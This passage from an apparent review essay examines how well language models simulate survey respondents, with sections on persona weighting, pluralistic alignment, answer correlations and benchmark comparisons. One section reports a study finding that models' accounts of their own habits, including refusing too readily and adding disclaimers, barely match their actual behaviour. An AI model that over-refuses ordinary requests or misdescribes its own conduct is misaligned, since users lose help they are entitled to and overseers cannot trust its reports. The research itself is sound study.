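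Ratto's other findings suggest that the models' errors go beyond the overall level of the answers. Depending on the topic, the models made groups too similar or too different, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Two models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Survey estimates for some of these groups are noisier because their samples are smaller, but a policymaker who relied on the simulations would still get the least accurate information about the people whom many policies are meant to help.

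### Whose personas, and from where

A simulated poll also depends on the list of people it simulates. Its overall result is

simulated share = Σ *w*<sub>c</sub> × *m*<sub>c</sub>,

where *w*<sub>c</sub> is the share of personas of type *c* and *m*<sub>c</sub> is the share of them who, according to the model, would give the answer. A mistake in the weights distorts the result even if the model is right about every type of person. Suppose 95 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats would vote for the Republican candidate, and the list has two percentage points too many Republicans and two too few Democrats. The candidate's share comes out 1.8 points too high and the margin 3.6 points too high. A frame that was slightly out of date could therefore have produced much of the Republican lean in the Senate test without any misjudgment by GPT-6 Sol.

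*Necessary for What?* systematically varies whose profile the model receives, where the profile comes from and how many details it contains, to test which uses of a simulated survey require a real panelist's record. If a researcher shuffles the profiles among the respondents, predictions for individuals get worse, but the combined distribution of answers stays the same because the model has still seen the same set of profiles. Someone who needs only that distribution might therefore be able to use invented people in realistic proportions instead of real records. This matters for privacy because data protection rules commonly limit the use of personal data to what a purpose requires.

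Even the real records gave poor results for comparing groups. The models kept differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, most of all for religion and ethnic origin, which are among the most sensitive details in a profile. Ratto found nearly the opposite on certain questions, where models erased differences in access to services and other lived experience and exaggerated other differences. The two studies used different surveys, and it isn't yet safe to assume that either pattern will hold for a new survey.

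Adding details to a persona can also make simulated answers differ where real people's answers don't. *Plausible but Not Valid* changed one demographic field at a time. The models' answers changed with every field, even where human answers didn't support an effect. Someone answering a survey question about banks may never think about their region or marital status, but a prompt that mentions only eight facts about a person makes each one look relevant.

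Wrong details in a persona make predictions even less accurate, as Lee and colleagues found with personas they inferred from shopping and film reviews. They looked only at groups defined by one trait, and acknowledge that narrower groups, such as young rural women, may be harder to simulate.

*Necessary for What?* proposes that survey organisations run an audit in which they simulate questions they have already asked and check which estimates improve when the model is given real records. The audit should use questions whose results the organisation never published, because otherwise the model might do well without the records by having read the answers.

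## What a good score says about alignment

A survey organisation that audits its simulations wants to know whether the estimates are accurate. Research papers often also conclude from a good score that the model is "aligned" with people, a word they use for three different claims. The first, representativeness, is that the model's answers without a persona match those of some population. The second, steerability, is that the model can imitate a group on request. The third, which is what AI developers usually mean by alignment, is that the model acts as people want it to.

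Any of these can be true when the other two are false. Suppose 20 percent of the public, and 40 percent of some group, tell a pollster they would object to a neighbour of another race. The table describes three hypothetical models, which a landlord also uses to screen rental applications.

| Model | Objects, without a persona | Objects, when answering as the group | Screening applications |
|---|---|---|---|
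| A | 20% | 20% | Marks some applicants down for their race |
| B | 0% | 40% | Marks some applicants down for their race |
| C | 0% | 0% | Treats all races alike |

Model A's answers match the public's but don't change with the persona. Model B predicts the group's prejudice exactly, so it would get a perfect score for steerability. Model C fails both survey tests, but it is the only one the landlord should use. A researcher who studies housing discrimination needs Model B's accurate figure of 40 percent, so the prediction isn't a fault in itself.

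The claims can also conflict. A chatbot that matched the public perfectly would express the prejudice in one conversation out of five, which is one reason Santurkar and colleagues warned against optimising for OpinionQA. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which compares models with the World Values Survey, reports that advanced models don't reflect the diversity of human values, and attributes this to training that deliberately makes them stable and controllable. If that is right, models are unrepresentative partly because they are trained to be predictable, which many users want.

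### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to handle disagreement among people, including distributional and steerable pluralism. A model has distributional pluralism if it is as likely to give each answer as members of a chosen population are, which is the claim about representativeness. It has steerable pluralism, which corresponds to steerability, if its answers faithfully reflect whatever group, value or school of thought the user names.

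None of the benchmarks tests for Overton pluralism, in which a model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.

In the invented gun example from the first section, 35 percent of people said that easy access to guns contributes "a great deal" to gun violence, and 15 percent said "not at all". A chatbot with distributional pluralism would give the first answer to 35 percent of users and the second to 15 percent, so each user would hear only one opinion. With steerable pluralism, it would give a Democrat's answer to anyone who asked for one. With Overton pluralism, it would explain the whole range of views to everyone.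 A pollster piloting a questionnaire needs distributional pluralism, but Overton pluralism is probably better for an undecided voter.

A model that has to choose a letter can't show Overton pluralism. A verbalised distribution comes closer because it lists every answer with its level of support, though it doesn't explain why people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that stating the support for each view could help prevent false balance, where a chatbot presents a fringe opinion as the equal of a common one.

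*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as widely used tests of distributional alignment. Such a test needs a target population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask who that should be for a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this question from how a model should respond to disagreement. OpinionQA's target population is adults in the United States. A high score can't show that this is the right population for a product with users in many other countries.

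### Does predicting people mean understanding them?

The argument for the benchmarks is that an assistant has to know something about people who may have little in common with its developers. To help someone write to their neighbours about a new homeless shelter, for example, it has to anticipate the neighbours' objections. A model that can predict such people's answers to new questions must have learned something about them.

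Some results meet that standard. Training on SubPOP improved models' predictions of answers to another organisation's survey. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes a preregistered test on questions new to a survey about subjects such as housing and transport. The model's predicted average answers had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's, while the correlation between people's answers in 2025 and 2026 was 0.98 on 44 other questions asked in both years. The model's accuracy varied greatly by subject. Its average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.05 for questions about connectivity and 0.17 for questions about neighbourhoods.

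Bad scores are also useful. GlobalOpinionQA showed that one model greatly overstated how conservative Russians are about sex, and a user who asked that model for advice about Russian colleagues might have got advice based on the same caricature.

However, a high score may not come from understanding the group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that a model that gives each answer a nearly equal share can appear to agree with a population whose opinions are divided. A model can also score well by predicting the national average for every group. The correlation of 0.71 was calculated across questions, not people, so it doesn't show that the model can tell one kind of person from another.

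Even a model that really understands people could use that knowledge to help or harm them, since doctors and fraudsters both need to predict what people believe. Most of these surveys cover topics such as guns, banks or religion, not AI systems. Someone's opinion on immigration doesn't reveal whether they want a chatbot to agree with them, argue with them or avoid the subject. A model with a poor score could still serve a person well by asking what they want.

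The benchmarks are better for finding faults in a model than for certifying that it is aligned, because caricaturing a group is a fault in almost any use, while accurate prediction is only part of what makes a model helpful.

### How answers fit together

Most of these benchmarks score each question separately, so they can't measure whether a simulated person's opinions go together the way a real person's do. In an invented population, half the people support stricter gun laws and half support abortion rights. The table shows how many people hold each combination of views in that population and in two simulations of it.

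| | Both | Gun laws only | Abortion rights only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Independent simulation | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Partisan simulation | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 |

Both simulations get each question exactly right, with 50 percent in favour, so their Wasserstein and total variation distances are zero. When each view has 50 percent support, the correlation is

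(both × neither − gun laws only × abortion rights only) ÷ 0.25,

which for the people is (0.40 × 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.10) ÷ 0.25 = 0.6. The partisan simulation leaves out the fifth of the population who hold one view without the other. An assistant that guessed its users' opinions in the same way would be wrong about all of these people.

In January 2026, Williams and colleagues compared such patterns on the World Values Survey. They simulated ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, both by giving Phi-3-mini a persona and by using OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. They took each group's average answer to each of 175 questions and calculated, for every pair of questions, whether groups with a high average on one also had a high average on the other. They then measured how well the simulated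 pattern of correlations matched the human one.

| | Match with the human pattern | Typical error in a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled human averages | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 |

OpinionGPT was closer than the persona to people's answers on individual questions for eight of the ten groups. It matched the pattern of correlations less well, although its correlations had a smaller typical error. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, the persona did better on both measures, with a match of 0.240 against OpinionGPT's −0.018 and a typical error of 0.676 against 0.718.

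The study correlates group averages, not individuals' answers. A model that got every group's average right would get a perfect score even if it paired the answers wrongly within each group, as the two invented simulations do. The result therefore shows that both methods got the differences between groups badly wrong. It also comes from a single small model.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured correlations between answers across individuals in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave three models the demographics, party and ideology of real respondents to American surveys. The models' answers resembled those in the partisan simulation. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of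 the variation. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model, had the most extreme results on every measure. It answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent.

Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem. If each answer in the partisan simulation flips with a probability of about 11 percent, the results match the human row of the table exactly. But each simulated person would then change about one answer in five when asked again, whereas many real people hold a stable mixture of views. Bang and colleagues found this loss of consistency with common remedies such as raising the randomness of the output, telling the model to avoid stereotypes or adding a life story. With one model, Qwen3.8-27B, these remedies cut the consistency of answers to between 33 and 59 percent of the human level.

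Their own method gives each persona a fixed level of interest in politics, a set of values and some issues on which it departs from its party. Personas with little interest in politics get more departures. On one survey, this brought consistency to 95 percent of the human level, with a correlation error of 1.68. Other personas had errors of 2.24 to 2.54 when adjusted to be about as consistent as people, and two human samples differed by 1.10. The method needs published results for each party to adjust the answers, so it can't measure opinions that nobody has polled.

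*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compares whole questionnaires. It matches each real person with the simulated person whose answers to 100 questions are most similar, and measures the distance between them. The score is the 95th percentile of these distances divided by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. A score of 1 means that the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would, and higher scores mean worse coverage. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey. Drawing every answer independently from the real shares, as in the independent simulation above, scored 1.16. That method had an advantage because the models didn't have the real shares, but the comparison shows how much a real person's combination of answers can differ from anything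 a model produces.

A model can closely match people's answers to single questions but poorly match the correlations between their answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) treated repeated conversations with a model, without personas, as different respondents. In one setup, a small Mistral model's average answers were about as close to Americans' as those of some other Western countries. But the distance between its correlations and Americans' was 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between any two countries in the study.

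### From multiple choice to free text and conduct

A benchmark score would be more informative about a chatbot if the opinions it chose from a list matched those it expressed in conversation. Early tests gave reason to doubt that they do. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements and four degrees of agreement but no neutral option. When the researchers didn't insist on a choice, even the most compliant model failed to choose on about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't make a choice, 63 gave arguments for both sides. The quiz can't record such replies, although they are close to the ideal of Overton pluralism.

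Röttger and colleagues then asked two models to take a clear stance in free text, for instance in a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. A Mistral model did the same with 23. No statement moved from disagreement to agreement, so the format itself probably accounts for part of the change, either because multiple choice makes the models more inclined to agree or because free text makes them more inclined to disagree.

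Even on the same multiple-choice question, a model's token probabilities may not match what it writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable answer letter with the full written reply on 414 OpinionQA questions. The two differed 66.2 percent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3 percent for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, because a model can give one letter a high probability and then write that it has no opinion. OpinionQA's original scores for tuned models came from token probabilities, so they may describe answers that users would seldom have seen.

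More recent studies have also looked at behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had models describe their own habits, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. People then rated the same models' replies to ordinary requests. Across five traits, the average correlation between description and behaviour was 0.09. It was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, and slightly negative for caution, although human raters and AI judges largely agreed on which models were cautious. The figures for single traits are imprecise because the study covered only 25 models, and it tested descriptions of habits rather than opinions on issues such as gun laws. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), which comes closer to testing opinions, found that six models' stated values poorly matched the actions they chose in scenarios from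 12 cultures.

People don't always act on the values they profess either, so a model that fails to do so isn't necessarily unlike them. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 Americans a standard questionnaire about values, then had them choose between actions in dilemmas based on Reddit posts. The correlation between the values they professed in the questionnaire and those they favoured in the dilemmas was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The average model and the average person also favoured much the same values in the dilemmas, with a correlation of 0.99.

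Despite that agreement on average, the models varied much less than people did. Any two of the ten models had nearly identical priorities in the dilemmas (correlations of 0.99 or more), while the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. A persona might restore some of the variety, but four models that Huang and colleagues tested did slightly worse, by at most 6.6 percentage points, when they had to act as a person who holds a value than when they had to pick the action that best fits it. The models' average accuracy at recognising the right action was 88.7 percent.

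The best evidence that survey answers and judgments are connected comes from changing one and checking whether the other changes. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained three small open models to give low ratings to survey statements about one value, such as security, without changing their other ratings. They then showed the models Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a person who had just got out of debt refused to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the person for refusing.

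Judgments shifted in the expected direction by 5 to 19 points on average, depending on the model, compared with models trained on unchanged ratings. Training on conformity had no such effect in any of the three models. However, the models chose from a fixed set of verdicts, and GPT-4o decided which value each post involved, although human reviewers mostly found its labels reasonable.

None of these experiments on conduct compares a persona's survey answers with what the same persona does. *QSTN* (2025) does report tests that compare free text with multiple choice. Models answered as members of a group, either by choosing an option or by writing a reply that another step sorted into the options. On a Pew survey from 2021, free text lowered the groups' total variation distance by 0.05 to 0.08. On an American election survey it made no significant difference, and on two German ones it helped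 a little or not at all. Group-level results can therefore hold in free text, even though single opinions often change.

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing a model in the setting that matters and limiting any claim to that setting. For example, a developer worried about slanted essays would test the model by having it write essays.

### The eight cases side by side

The next table lists one main test from each of the eight cases. "Exposure" is the risk of contamination for a current model.

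| Test | Human source | What the model predicts | Persona | Metric | Floor | Ceiling | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 15 Pew polls, 2017–2021 | Shares of the public or a group | None or one trait | 1 − scaled Wasserstein distance | None in the score | None in the score | High |
| Census test | American Community Survey, 2019 | Shares of the public | None | Entropy, KL divergence | Equal shares | None needed, as sampling noise is tiny | High |
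| GlobalOpinionQA | Pew's international polls, World Values Survey | Shares of a country | None or a country | 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance | None in the score | None in the score | High |
| SubPOP | Pew polls, General Social Survey | Shares of a group | One trait | Wasserstein distance | Equal shares | Resampled respondents | High for the older polls |
| SimBench | 20 datasets | Shares of participants or a subgroup | Description of participants, sometimes with one trait | Total variation, rescaled | Equal shares | None in the score | High for polls, varied elsewhere |
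| Twin-2K-500 | 2,058 Americans, 2025 | One person's answer | Hundreds of earlier answers | Accuracy, correlation | Random answers | The person's own retest | Low for individuals, high for famous experiments |
| RFPN | Replies to CNN on Twitter, 2017–2019 | Sentiment and text of one reply | Profile and earlier tweets | Accuracy, F1, correlation | Most common label | None; labellers agreed 81.3% of the time | Possible |
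| Senate simulation | 14 races, November 2026 | Margin in a state | Drawn from a table of voter types | Error in the margin | None; compared with polling averages | Exact count | None for the results |

Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly, if only because their scales differ. In the gun example, the same overconfident model scores 0.77 on OpinionQA's measure, 0.55 on GlobalOpinionQA's and −4 on SimBench's. A prediction of equal shares for every answer scores 0.88, 0.86 and 55.

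Differences in scale are the easiest to fix. If researchers publish their models' raw predictions, anyone can recalculate the scores with another metric and add a missing floor or ceiling.

The unit of prediction is a more serious obstacle, because no formula converts a score for individuals into one for groups. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the views of 340 Americans on vaccines and scored the same predictions both ways. On whether vaccines are safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as a standard statistical model on a measure of agreement with individuals (0.32 against 0.34). But it predicted that 34 percent of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4 percent did. On a question about federal oversight of vaccines, writing the prompt as a formal survey record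 made the model's predictions agree more with individuals' answers but made the overall distribution less accurate. A ranking of models or prompts on Twin-2K-500 could therefore differ from one on SubPOP even if both used the same people and questions.

The personas differ just as much between benchmarks. Some give the model one trait and others give it several hundred of the person's earlier answers, so a higher score with the second kind may reflect only the extra information. Exposure to the polls during training is the hardest difference to correct for, because nobody can remove a published poll from a finished model's training. If a new model scores higher than an old one on OpinionQA, it may be better at predicting Americans' opinions, or its training data may only have included more reports of the same polls.
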